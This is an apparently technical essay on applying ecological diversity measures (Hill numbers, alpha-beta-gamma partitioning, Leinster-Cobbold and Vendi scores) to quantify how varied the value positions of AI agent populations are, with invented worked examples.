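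### Why entropy and the Gini-Simpson index mislead

Many studies report entropy without converting it to an effective number. Others report the *Gini-Simpson index*, which is the chance that two random answers differ. Entropy ranks populations the same way as the Hill number of order 1, and the Gini-Simpson index ranks them the same way as the Hill number of order 2. But the size of a difference in either measure can mislead readers about how much more diverse one population is than another.

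Jost compares using entropy as diversity to using a sphere's radius as its volume. The radius is a good index of volume, but an engineer who used it in place of the volume in an equation would get dangerously wrong results. Most people would agree that sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight, but their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits.

The error can be large. Suppose a continent has 30 million equally common species and a plague wipes out half of the species. The entropy, in natural logarithms, falls by only 4%, from 17.2 to 16.5, and the Gini-Simpson index falls from 0.99999997 to 0.99999993. The effective number of species falls from 30 million to 15 million at every order.

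Entropy can fall by a larger percentage when the loss of diversity is smaller. In an example that Leinster adapts from Jost, a plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species lowers entropy by 17%, while losing one species out of four lowers it by 21%.

With numbers closer to those for AI agents, the distortion is smaller but still serious. If a population has ten equally common positions and updating the agents removes five of them, entropy falls by 30% and the Gini-Simpson index by 11%. A developer who reported that the update had "reduced diversity by 11%" would hide the loss of half the positions.

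To convert an index to an effective number, Jost sets the observed value equal to the value the index would have for D equally common species, then solves for D. For D equal shares, the Gini-Simpson index is 1 − 1/D. The first invented population has an index of 0.48, so 1 − 1/D = 0.48 and D = 1/0.52 ≈ 1.92, the Hill number of order 2. The same method turns entropy into the Hill number of order 1. Researchers can therefore convert published scores without going back to the original answers.

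### The replication principle and the axioms

Effective numbers give a sensible result for the plague because they satisfy the *replication principle*. If several groups of equal size have the same list of shares but no positions in common, the diversity of the whole must equal the diversity of one group multiplied by the number of groups. Two such groups with 2.56 effective positions each must have 5.12 together.

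Leinster uses another of Jost's arguments to show what happens without this principle. An oil company plans work that would destroy all wildlife on 8 of 16 equally sized islands. Each island has a diversity of 4 and no species lives on more than one, so the total would fall from 64 to 32. If diversity is measured by entropy, the company can say that 83% of it will survive, since log 32 is 83% of log 64. Environmentalists can use the same calculation to say that the 8 islands to be destroyed contain 83% of the diversity. Both calculations are correct, but they imply losses of 17% and 83%, when any sensible measure would give 50%.

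Under a version of the principle that Jost takes from Hill, the Hill number exactly doubles if a researcher splits every species into equal numbers of males and females and counts each sex as a separate species. This is awkward for values because researchers who study them often have no clear reason to stop dividing them at one level of detail, whereas biologists have good reasons not to split species by sex.

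Splitting only some positions can distort the comparison further. Suppose a researcher divides honesty in the first population into two equal positions, volunteering bad news and telling the truth when asked. The score at order 2 rises from 1.92 to 3.64, although no agent has changed its answers. Splitting fairness in the same way would raise it only to 1.94. So at high orders, researchers need to take the most care in defining the common positions.

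Leinster proves that Hill numbers are the only measures that satisfy six conditions. Translated from species to value positions, they are:

1. Listing the positions in a different order does not change the score.
2. Adding a position that no agent takes does not change the score.
3. Small changes in the shares of positions already present cause only small changes in the score.
4. A population with one position scores 1.
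5. The score obeys the replication principle.
6. If a population consists of groups with no positions in common, replacing one group with an equally large and at least equally diverse group, still with no overlap, never lowers the total.

Entropy and the Gini-Simpson index both fail the fourth and fifth conditions. The sixth is less obvious, but it rules out some compromises, such as averaging the Hill numbers of orders 0 and 2 to avoid choosing an order. This average meets the first five conditions. It gives the group with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 a score of 2.96, and a group with three equal positions a slightly higher score of 3.

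We can combine each group with another group of the same size that always favours loyalty, a position found in neither original group. The combination with the first group scores 3.82, and the one with the second scores 3.5. Replacing the first group with the more diverse second group therefore lowers the total, so the averaged measure is inconsistent.

The six conditions still allow negative orders. Leinster excludes them by also requiring that no list of shares score higher than an even split over the same positions.

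*The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026) gives a related argument for genetics, where the problem is to measure how many gene variants effectively contribute to a trait. The argument averages the variants' rarities, where a variant's rarity is one over its share. Each rarity is a number of variants, so the average should be one too, which means that doubling every rarity must double the average. Within the broad class of averages that transform the numbers, take their ordinary mean and then reverse the transformation, only those that produce Hill numbers meet this requirement.

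These proofs greatly narrow the choice of measure, but they don't determine the order, and they apply only if the shares are all that matters and the replication principle is desirable. Most objections to Hill numbers concern one of these points.

### The dispute over "true diversity"

Jost calls effective numbers "true diversities", a name that has annoyed other researchers. Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008) argue in *Is there a "true" diversity?* that the name is misleading.

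Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, argue that diversity measures need not always satisfy the replication principle. They accept that for conservation, a hundred equally common species should count as twice as diverse as fifty. But many ecological processes are not linear, and adding a sixth species to a community of five may matter much more than adding a 501st to a community of 500. Entropy reflects this, rising by 0.18 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, whereas Hill numbers rise by 1 in both. Ricotta and Feoli conclude that all these measures describe uncertainty, and that Hill numbers are merely the ones that respond linearly to added species.

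Their point partly applies to AI agents. A second position gives users their first alternative, while a 51st probably helps very few of them. But the benefit of each added position may not decline at the rate built into entropy or the Gini-Simpson index. It seems better to count positions with a Hill number and then study separately how the benefit to users changes with the count.

The Gini-Simpson index is still the right number to report for how likely two random answers are to differ, but it shouldn't be reported as an amount of diversity. Jost's later article, *What do we mean by diversity?*, makes a more modest claim than before, concluding that the effective number seems to capture most, though not all, of what biologists mean by "diversity".

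Newman and Peres-Neto argue that choosing the order "is not a scientific decision", because the choice expresses a judgment about how much rare species matter. They describe a biologist who must recommend which of two sites to open to development. One site has more species, the other is more even, and their profiles cross, so the data can't determine which to recommend. An operator choosing between the two invented populations of agents would face the same problem, and the order would determine how much the minority positions count.

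Jost regards order 1 as special because it is the only order that weighs each species exactly by its frequency, without favouring common or rare ones. *What and Whose Knowledge?* similarly uses order 1 because it balances frequent and rare claims. This makes order 1 a reasonable default, but weighing positions by their frequency is also a choice about how much minority positions should count. Someone who thinks that every position deserves equal recognition has no reason to accept that choice.

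The choice of order becomes easier once the researcher has a specific question. If users can search for an agent that shares their priorities, order 0 fits well, because it mostly matters whether a position is available at all. Order 2 suits someone who wants to know how often a second opinion would repeat the first. A regulator who fears that one position will crowd out the rest could look at order infinity. Deciding which of these questions matters most is still a value judgment.

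### Information the formula leaves out

Hill numbers treat all positions as equally different. Leinster points out that ten equally common species of larch get the same score as ten very different kinds of tree. In the same way, a population divided between two shades of honesty scores as high as one divided between honesty and loyalty. (Ecologists have a version of the formula that takes similarity into account.)

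The same problem arises when researchers count agents or models instead of positions. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, which studied knowledge rather than values, used the Hill number of order 1 for groups of models and weighted every model in a group equally. With equal weights, the Hill number equals the number of models. That is adequate for an experiment that compares groups of different sizes, but it would give a score of 10 to the ten models whose choices among Schwartz values were almost identical.

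The formula also ignores which position has which share. The three medical agents in the earlier example score nearly the same at order 2 whether they are weighted by users (2.88) or by running copies (2.92), but honesty is the leading position in the first case and fairness in the second. A population in which 70% of answers favoured cruelty would have the same profile as one in which 70% favoured honesty, if the other shares matched.

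Finally, a Hill number for pooled answers cannot separate the varied, single-minded and paired agents. All three populations score exactly 4 at every order.

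## Splitting diversity into within-agent and between-agent parts

Ecologists' methods can tell the varied, single-minded and paired agents apart if we treat each agent as a site. Three numbers then describe a population. *Gamma*, or pooled diversity, is the Hill number of all the answers taken together. *Alpha*, or within-agent diversity, is the average Hill number of a single agent's answers. *Beta*, or between-agent diversity, is the ratio of the two:

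beta = gamma ÷ alpha.

| Population | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied agents | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Single-minded agents | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Paired agents | 2 | 2 | 4 |

These values are the same at every order q, because each agent's positions are equally common and so are the positions in the pool.

Beta is an effective number of distinct agents, meaning the number of equally weighted agents with no positions in common that would give the same ratio. It is 1 for the four varied agents and 2 for the four paired agents. We need beta to measure plurality across agents, because gamma is 4 in all three populations and alpha measures only the diversity within each agent.

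Beta at order 1 is also the exponential of the *mutual information* between sites and species, as Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to partition diversity*. Mutual information is how much knowing the site reduces our uncertainty about the species. For agents, we can count this reduction in yes/no questions. If we know which single-minded agent is about to answer, we no longer need the two questions it would otherwise take to identify its position. Knowing the agent removes one question for the paired agents and none for the varied agents. Raising 2 to these powers gives betas of 4, 2 and 1.

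Beta should not be reported alone, because it doesn't show how many positions the population covers. If two agents always favour honesty and two always favour autonomy, beta is 2, as it is for the paired agents, but gamma is only 2.

Beta also depends on whether each dilemma has its own table or all dilemmas share one. Suppose one agent always favours honesty in the first dilemma and fairness in the second, and another does the reverse. With separate tables, each dilemma has an alpha of 1 and a beta of 2. A shared table gives an alpha of 2 and a beta of 1, as if the agents did not differ.

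### Which average to use for alpha

When agents differ in how varied their own answers are, as they usually do, the arithmetic mean of their Hill numbers can give the wrong beta. Suppose one agent always favours honesty, and another splits its answers evenly between autonomy, avoiding harm and fairness. Their diversities are 1 and 3, so the mean is 2. The pooled shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so gamma at order 2 is 3. Dividing 3 by 2 gives a beta of 1.5, but beta should be 2 because the agents have no values in common.

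The remedy is to average before the last step of the Hill formula. At order 2, the chance that two answers from the same agent match is 1 for the first agent and 1/3 for the second. The average chance is 2/3, so alpha is 1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5 and beta is 2. For agents of equal weight, the general formula is

alpha = (average over agents of (p₁^q + p₂^q + …))^(1/(1 − q)),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are one agent's shares. At order 1, we average the agents' entropies and then take the exponential. Only at order 0 does the formula reduce to the ordinary average of the agents' Hill numbers.

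Here are the results for the three medical agents from the earlier example, with equal weights.

| Order q | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 3.92 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 1.82 | 3.85 |

Alpha and gamma fall as the order rises, as Hill numbers always do, but beta rises here. The agents mostly take the same positions, so they look alike at order 0. But their leading positions differ (honesty, avoiding harm and fairness), and higher orders give those positions more weight. A researcher who reports a single beta has to state its order.

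### Why ecologists divide instead of subtracting

Ecologists long disagreed about whether beta should be gamma divided by alpha or gamma minus alpha. Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, approached the dispute by listing what an intuitive split should satisfy. Translated from sites to agents, the five requirements are:

1. Alpha and beta are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.
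2. A given number means the same amount of diversity whether it is an alpha, a beta or a gamma.
3. Alpha is some kind of average of the agents' own diversities.
4. Alpha and beta together determine gamma.
5. Alpha is never greater than gamma.

A simple case shows why these requirements lead to multiplication. If N equally weighted agents each have a diversity of D and no two share a position, gamma is N × D by the replication principle. Alpha is D because every agent has that diversity. Beta is the effective number of distinct agents and must be independent of alpha, so it is N. Gamma is therefore alpha times beta. Because the fourth requirement makes gamma depend only on alpha and beta, the same rule holds for agents that overlap.

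Subtracting Shannon entropies still works, because entropy is the logarithm of an effective number, and subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the effective numbers. Subtraction is a problem for the Gini-Simpson index, the chance that two random answers differ.

Suppose two agents favour honesty in 90% and 70% of their answers and autonomy in the rest. Their Gini-Simpson indices are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The pooled index is 0.32, a difference of 0.02. Suppose two other agents each spread their answers evenly over 36 positions and share none of them. Each has an index of 0.972 and the pooled index is 0.986, a difference of 0.014. By this measure, the two agents with nothing in common are more alike than the two that mostly favour honesty. This happens because each agent's index is already so close to the maximum of 1 that pooling can hardly raise it, even when the second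 agent adds 36 new positions. Dividing the pooled effective number of positions by the within-agent effective number instead gives 1.03 for the first pair and 72 ÷ 36 = 2 for the second.

Subtracting alpha from gamma measures something different, which is how many more effective positions the population has than the average agent. The difference is 3 for the single-minded agents and 2 for the paired ones. But it depends on alpha. For two agents with no overlap, it is 1 if each has one position and 36 if each has 36.

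AI researchers who separate variation within agents from variation between them usually split the variance and report the between-agent part as a fraction of the total. Two populations can have the same fraction but very different amounts of variance. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compared the language, not the values, of accounts on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and PTT, a Taiwanese online forum. Differences between accounts made up about 47% of the variance on both, but the variances were 5.84 times as large on MoltBook, where agents differed more from one another and each agent also changed more over time.

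Schaeffer and colleagues introduced alpha, beta and gamma diversity to machine-learning readers in their study of metaphors. They used Rao's quadratic entropy, the average dissimilarity between two randomly drawn items, which can be split exactly into within-model and between-model parts that add up to the total. The average within-model score was about 0.191 and the pooled score about 0.341, so more than half of the pooled variety was present within a typical model. This is evidence about how models write, and their values might divide differently.

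### When some agents count for more

Four single-minded agents have a beta of 4 only if they have equal weights. If one has a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, gamma at order 1 falls to 1.80. Alpha is still 1, so beta is also 1.80. The agents differ from one another as much as before, but most users will only meet the one with the largest weight.

Averaging is harder with unequal weights. Jost starts from agents with no positions in common. Write S for the sum p₁^q + p₂^q + … over one agent's shares, and *w* for the agent's weight. The corresponding sum for the pool is then the total of *w*^q × S over all agents. If every agent has the same S, alpha must correspond to that S, which leaves the total of *w*^q as the part belonging to beta. Dividing it out gives

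alpha = (total of *w*^q × S ÷ total of *w*^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

Since alpha is supposed to be independent of how much the agents overlap, the formula must also hold when they do overlap. Oddly, the formula raises the weights to the power q. With weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the first agent counts 8 times as much as the second at order 1 but 64 times as much at order 2. At order 0 the weights have no effect.

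This formula can break the fifth requirement. In one of Jost's examples, a community with a weight of 0.995 has three species with shares of 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14, and another with a weight of 0.005 has the same species with shares of 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. At order 2, alpha is 1.868 and gamma is 1.865, so beta is slightly below 1, which would mean fewer than one distinct community. The small community is less diverse than the large one and lowers gamma, but it has almost no influence on alpha because the formula squares its weight.

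With equal weights, Jost proves that alpha never exceeds gamma at any order. With unequal weights, Jost concludes that only the Shannon measures, those of order 1, split into meaningful independent parts. At that order the weights enter as they are, and the entropy of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the entropies being mixed. (Order 0 avoids the contradiction too, but only by ignoring the weights.)

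Another option, which Reeve and colleagues use, is to keep each agent's ordinary weight at every order, so that alpha becomes (total of *w* × S)^(1/(1 − q)). Their alpha never exceeds gamma when all positions count as wholly distinct. Multiplying it by their beta gives gamma at order 1, but generally not at other orders. Routledge used similar multiplicative expressions in 1979. The two kinds of alpha are the same at order 1 and whenever the weights are equal.

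AI agents usually have unequal weights, because a few systems serve most users. Order 1 is then the safest choice for splitting diversity into alpha and beta. Researchers can still report gamma at other orders, since gamma doesn't require an average over agents.

### Comparing populations of different sizes

Beta can't exceed the number of agents. A beta of 3 is close to the maximum for four agents but tiny for forty. If we want to know how distinct the agents are from one another, rather than how many distinct agents they amount to, we have to rescale beta by its maximum. Several formulas give 0 when all agents are identical and 1 when none overlap. For N agents of equal weight, three of them are:

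| Formula | Paired agents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| (beta − 1) ÷ (N − 1) | 0.33 | distinct agents beyond the first, as a fraction of the most possible |
| log(beta) ÷ log(N) | 0.50 | information about the agent that an answer carries, as a fraction of the most possible (at order 1) |
| (1 − 1/beta) ÷ (1 − 1/N) | 0.67 | the fraction of pooled diversity missing from the average agent, relative to the most possible |

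The paired agents score anywhere from one third to two thirds, so a "normalised beta" means little unless the researcher gives the formula.

Normalising also makes the dispute about subtraction matter much less. Chao, Chiu and Hsieh (2012), in *Proposing a resolution to debates on diversity partitioning*, showed that subtracting alpha from gamma and dividing gamma by alpha lead to the same normalised measures. For a given alpha, the maximum of gamma − alpha is (N − 1) × alpha. Dividing the actual difference by this maximum gives (gamma − alpha) ÷ ((N − 1) × alpha), which simplifies to the first formula, (beta − 1) ÷ (N − 1). This only works with effective numbers, so it doesn't justify using the raw Gini-Simpson difference.

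With unequal weights, the maximum beta is lower than N. At order 1, it is the Hill number of the weights. For the four single-minded agents with weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, this maximum is 1.80, which equals their beta. Dividing the logarithm of beta by the logarithm of this maximum therefore gives 1, which means the agents are completely distinct even though the population is lopsided.

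A normalised score should not replace beta. Suppose an operator starts a second copy of each single-minded agent and counts the copies as separate agents. Beta correctly stays at 4, because the copies add no new values. The first normalised formula falls from 1 to 3/7, or 0.43, because there are now eight agents.

The list of positions also limits beta, because gamma can't exceed the number of positions on the list and beta therefore can't exceed that number divided by alpha. On a list of four positions, the maximum beta is 1 for the varied agents and 2 for the paired agents. The paired agents are therefore as distinct as the list allows, despite their normalised scores of 0.33 to 0.67. Jost's independence assumes that each new agent can add new positions. On a fixed list, such as Schwartz's ten values, high within-agent diversity limits how much agents can differ from each other.

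Measures based on traits also change with the size of the population. Xu and colleagues studied the values of multicultural agent systems with 2 to 19 agents and reported the most diverse subset at each size. The average distance between agents falls as these subsets grow, because the two most distant agents are further apart than the average pair among all 19. Xu and colleagues therefore compared each system with human societies at the same number of agents. The gap between the systems and human societies was small for the smallest systems and widened as the number of agents increased.

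Researchers who compare agents in pairs need a similarity index that is consistent with their diversity measure. In Jost's example of three equally diverse communities of equal size, pooling the two most similar must produce less diversity than pooling the two least similar. Otherwise, one pair could be closest by the similarity index and another by the diversity measure. To rule this out, the index must depend only on beta and fall as beta rises. An operator could run into this contradiction by using one measure to find near-duplicate agents and another to estimate the diversity lost by removing them.

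### Scoring each agent

A single beta for the population doesn't show which agents make it diverse. Reeve and colleagues score each subcommunity separately and average the scores. Their method also allows for similarity between species, but is easier to follow when all positions are treated as wholly distinct.

For each position that an agent takes, divide the pooled share by the agent's own share. An agent that favours honesty 60% of the time in a population that does so 23% of the time gets a ratio of 0.39 for honesty. Averaging the ratios over the agent's answers, with the same kind of average as for a Hill number, gives its *representativeness*. The score is 1 if the agent's shares match the pool exactly. Two more scores follow:

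redundancy = representativeness ÷ the agent's weight

distinctiveness = 1 ÷ redundancy.

Redundancy measures how much of an agent's contribution would remain in the rest of the population if the agent were switched off. It is 1 if no other agent shares any of the agent's positions, and N if all N agents are identical and have equal weights. Each single-minded agent therefore has a redundancy of 1, each paired agent 2 and each varied agent 4.

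The three medical agents, with equal weights and at order 1, score as follows.

| Agent | Own diversity | Representativeness | Redundancy | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mostly honesty) | 2.45 | 0.57 | 1.70 | 0.59 |
| B (mostly avoiding harm) | 2.56 | 0.76 | 2.27 | 0.44 |
| C (mostly fairness) | 2.59 | 0.63 | 1.89 | 0.53 |

Agent A has the least varied answers but is the most distinctive. Removing Agent B would matter least, although it favours one position more heavily than the others do. That position, avoiding harm, is also the most common overall, and at least half of B's other answers could come from anywhere in the pool. The reciprocals of the agents' representativeness values are 1.76, 1.32 and 1.59, which are three estimates of the number of distinct agents. Their geometric mean, 1.55, is the population's beta.

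The framework also defines a gamma for each agent, which measures how rare the agent's positions are, on average, in the whole pool. At order 1, gamma equals the agent's own diversity divided by its representativeness. It is 4.33 for A, 4.12 for C and 3.39 for B, so an answer from A contributes the most to pooled diversity.

Weights affect these scores differently. If A has 80% of the users and the others have 10% each, A's distinctiveness rises to 0.88 and C's falls to 0.35. C's representativeness is only 0.28, against 0.90 for A, so the fall doesn't mean that C has become more typical. C's distinctiveness is low because A and B, which together serve nine times as many users, give many of the answers on the positions that C takes. Representativeness is more useful for finding the agent with the most unusual priorities, and redundancy for deciding which agent could be switched off with the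 least loss.

An agent's redundancy also depends on the order. At order 0, an agent reaches the minimum redundancy of 1 only if no other agent takes any of its positions. At order infinity, it needs only one position that no other agent takes, even if it takes that position once in a hundred answers. An operator using redundancy to decide which agents to retire could therefore make very different choices at order 0 and at order infinity.

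Reeve and colleagues reject Jost's fourth requirement, that alpha and beta determine gamma, but accept four others. They argue that dividing the alpha, beta and gamma of the whole among its parts is more important than dividing gamma into alpha and beta. They also want the results to be *invariant under shattering*, meaning that cutting a well-mixed site into smaller, identical pieces must not change the number of distinct sites.

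Jost's measures fail this test except at order 1. In the earlier example, one agent always favours honesty and the other divides its answers among three other positions. At order 2, alpha is 1.5, beta is 2 and gamma is 3. If the operator runs the second agent as two identical copies, each with half its weight, and a researcher records them as separate agents, gamma is still 3 but Jost's alpha falls to 1.29. Beta, the effective number of distinct agents, rises to 2.33 even though the two copies are identical. Under Reeve and colleagues' formulas, alpha and beta remain 1.5 and 2.

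The drawback is that Reeve and colleagues' alpha and beta don't always multiply to give gamma. For the medical agents at order 2, their product is 3.83, slightly below the gamma of 3.85. For AI agents, this drawback seems worth accepting at orders other than 1, because copies are easy to make and researchers may not know which agents are copies. At order 1, the drawback disappears because the two frameworks agree when all positions count as wholly distinct.

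### Answers, agents, backbone models and developers

AI agents come in groups within groups. Several agents may run on one backbone model, and one developer may supply several models. We can calculate a beta for each level by dividing the diversity of a pool by the average diversity of the pools one level down. The intermediate pools cancel when we multiply these ratios:

gamma = diversity within agents × beta between agents on the same model × beta between models from the same developer × beta between developers.

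In an invented example, eight agents have equal weight and each favours only one value. Developers X and Y each have two backbone models, and each model runs two agents. On each of X's models, one agent favours honesty and the other autonomy. On each of Y's models, one agent favours avoiding harm and the other fairness.

| Pool | Average diversity | Beta at this level |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | – |
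| All agents on one backbone model | 2 | 2 |
| All agents from one developer | 2 | 1 |
| All eight agents | 4 | 2 |

A beta calculated over all eight agents would be 4, but it would not show where the differences come from. The separate ratios show that the two agents on each model differ, that a developer's second model adds no new positions, and that the developers differ from each other. Dropping one of X's models would remove no positions, but dropping X would remove two.

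With unequal weights, this calculation is also safest at order 1, where no level can have a beta below 1. The calculation can't separate levels that coincide. For example, if every developer supplies only one model, any difference between developers is also a difference between models. Similarly, if agents running on different models are given different instructions, the effects of the instructions may look like differences between models. An experimenter can separate the two by running the same set of instructions on every model.

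Measuring variation at the lowest level requires repeated answers from each agent. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) simulated traffic in which language models controlled the cars, and tested whether differences between drivers reflected stable driving styles or random variation between calls to the model. In most runs, the standard deviation between calls was 1.9 to 4.8 times the standard deviation between drivers. The study measured driving decisions rather than values, but the same question arises whenever agents that share a model appear to disagree. With only a few answers from each agent, random variation can produce a beta above 1 even when the agents are identical.

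*The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of three backbone models on several tasks, with five runs per model. On two tasks, the variance between models was at least twice the variance between runs of the same model, and on two others it was only slightly larger. The study concludes that when variation within models dominates, adding a different model generally helps no more than running the same one again. On one task, however, the variance between models was only 0.2 times that within them, yet a mixed team's best answer was still better because one model's average score was much higher than another's. A team can benefit from one strong member in this way because task scores rank answers from worse to better. Value positions usually have no such ranking, so the benefit of adding a model depends more on whether it brings positions that the others lack.

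Models from the same developer are not always more alike than models in general. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) gave language models a word-fluency task and measured, for each pair of models, the share of the smaller vocabulary that also appeared in the larger one. The average overlap was 0.74 across all 21 models, 0.90 among Anthropic's models and 0.72 among OpenAI's. The OpenAI average was low largely because of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study measured vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether values cluster by developer.

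Reeve and colleagues show that if two groups have no positions in common, an agent's redundancy and distinctiveness are the same whether we compare it with its own group or with the whole population. In the example, X's honesty agents have a redundancy of 2 both among X's agents and among all eight. If one of Y's agents switched to honesty, X's honesty agents would become more redundant in the whole population but not among X's agents. Agents from different developers will usually share some positions, so a researcher has to recalculate the scores for each population.

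## Allowing for values that resemble one another

Hill numbers treat honesty and candour as no more alike than honesty and fairness. A researcher can merge honesty and candour into one position, but that treats them as identical.

*Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) presents a measure that lets the researcher treat positions as partly similar. It needs the share of agents holding each position and a *similarity matrix*, a table that gives each pair of positions a similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same).

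### From shares to ordinariness

The *ordinariness* of a position is the average similarity between an answer on that position and an answer drawn at random from the population. If Z_ij is the similarity between positions *i* and *j*, the ordinariness of position *i* is

(Zp)_i = Z_i1 × p₁ + Z_i2 × p₂ + …

A position is ordinary if it is common or if it resembles common positions. Leinster and Cobbold take the same kind of average as a Hill number, but of one over the ordinariness instead of one over the share:

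D = (p₁ × (Zp)₁^(q − 1) + p₂ × (Zp)₂^(q − 1) + …)^(1/(1 − q)).

The shares p₁, p₂ and so on still determine how much each position counts in the average. As with Hill numbers, the values at orders 1 and infinity are limits of the formula.

In an example population with four equally common positions, honesty and candour have a similarity of 0.5, as do fairness and equality, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Each position has an ordinariness of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The effective number is therefore 1 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 2.67 at every order, compared with a Hill number of 4.

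Allowing for similarity can never raise the score. A position's similarity is 1 to itself and never negative to any other, so its ordinariness is at least as large as its share. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, which applied the measure to landmarks in AI-generated pictures of Vienna, incorrectly states that the Hill number, which ignores similarity, is always the smaller score. Its own results contradict this, since the Hill numbers went up to 6 while the similarity-sensitive numbers stayed below 3.5.

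The choice of categories matters less with this measure. In the earlier example where 70% of answers favoured honesty, splitting honesty into two equal positions raised the order-2 Hill number from 1.92 to 3.64. If the two positions have a similarity of 0.9, the score rises only to 2.02.

Allowing for similarity can also change which population ranks as more diverse. In the earlier example, population X divided its answers equally among four positions (avoiding harm and three kinds of truth-telling), while population Y had three unrelated positions. At order 2, X scores 4 if the kinds of truth-telling have nothing in common and 1.6 if they are the same. Y scores 3, so it is more diverse than X whenever the similarity between the kinds of truth-telling is above 0.22.

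Leinster and Cobbold found such a reversal in data on butterflies in an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as completely distinct, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse than the canopy at orders above about 1, because most of the canopy's butterflies belonged to one genus.

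### Rao's quadratic entropy

At order 2, Leinster and Cobbold's measure is one over the average similarity of two answers drawn at random. *Rao's quadratic entropy*, or Q, is the average *dissimilarity* of two such answers:

Q = the sum, over all *i* and *j*, of p_i × p_j × (1 − Z_ij).

In the example with two pairs, the average similarity is 0.375, so Q is 0.625. The effective number is 1 ÷ (1 − Q), which again gives 2.67.

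The conversion matters because Q, like the Gini-Simpson index, levels off as the number of positions grows. The two are equal when all positions are wholly distinct, in which case 2, 4 and 100 equally common positions give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99.

The conversion also requires every dissimilarity to lie between 0 and 1. Researchers often calculate Q from raw distances, which can exceed 1. In one example in *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024), Q reaches 1.5, which would convert to −2 positions. Dividing all distances by the largest possible distance avoids this.

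### Moderate positions can lower the score

Suppose one position is to tell patients everything at once, and another is to tell them only what they ask about. A researcher judges the similarity between these to be 0, and gives a compromise, telling patients everything gradually, a similarity of 0.7 to each. A population split evenly between the two opposed positions has an effective number of 2. If it is split evenly among all three, the effective number falls to 1.55 at order 2 and 1.59 at order 0. The order-0 Hill number would instead rise to 3.

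This happens because the compromise resembles both of the opposed positions. In the population split between those two positions, the compromise would have an ordinariness of 0.7, while each position has an ordinariness of 0.5. Each answer that moves to the compromise makes the population more ordinary on average.

*Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) proved that for any symmetric similarity matrix, some set of shares gives the highest possible diversity at every order at once. Those shares may leave out some positions, and they are often unequal even when every position is included. For example, if honesty and candour have a similarity of 0.8 and fairness resembles neither, diversity is highest when fairness makes up 47% of the answers and the other two 26% each. At order 2, the diversity of this population is 2.11, compared with 1.96 for an even three-way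 split.

Measures based on average distance favour extremes in the same way. In *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025) placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between points reached its maximum, 0.91, with four points on each corner. It was only 0.71 for an arrangement that looks more diverse because it covers the square. An operator who selected agents to maximise such a score could end up with several copies of each extreme and none in between.

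Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose that replacing an object with a copy of another should always lower diversity. Leinster and Cobbold's measure breaks this rule. With three agents, one for each position on telling patients, replacing the moderate agent with a copy of either of the others raises the order-2 score from 1.55 to 1.80.

Two further rules are that the score should rise whenever a distance grows, and that small changes in distance should change it only slightly. None of the existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined satisfied all three rules. They constructed two measures that do, but these take too long to compute to be practical. It therefore seems safer to use diversity scores to describe a population than to use them as a target when designing one.

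### The Vendi Score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) developed another similarity-sensitive measure for machine learning. It needs only a similarity between each pair of answers, not a set of categories. The researcher makes a table of these similarities, with one row and one column per answer, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The *eigenvalues* of this table, which add up to 1, take the place of shares. They measure how much of the variety lies along each of several independent directions. The Vendi Score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these eigenvalues.

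In the example with two pairs, four answers (one per position) are enough. Each pair has one direction for what its positions share and one for what separates them. With a similarity of 0.5, each pair has an eigenvalue of 0.375 for the shared part and 0.125 for the difference. The score from all four eigenvalues is 3.51.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula. If different positions have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the same as the shares, and the result is the ordinary Hill number. Otherwise, the score can differ from Leinster and Cobbold's, as it does for the two pairs:

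| Measure | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill number | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leinster and Cobbold | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Vendi Score | 4 | 3.51 | 3.20 | 2.67 |

The disagreement is easiest to explain at order 2, where Leinster and Cobbold's measure is one over the average similarity and the Vendi Score is one over the average *squared* similarity. Squaring turns 0.5 into 0.25, so the average falls from 0.375 to 0.3125 and the score rises from 2.67 to 3.20. Squaring never increases a number between 0 and 1, so if all similarities are in that range, the order-2 Vendi Score is never lower than Leinster and Cobbold's measure.

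In Leinster and Cobbold's measure, the order determines how much unusual positions count, so it makes no difference here, where all four are equally ordinary. The order in the Vendi Score instead determines how much the minor directions count. At order 0, the score counts honesty and candour as two full positions if they differ at all.

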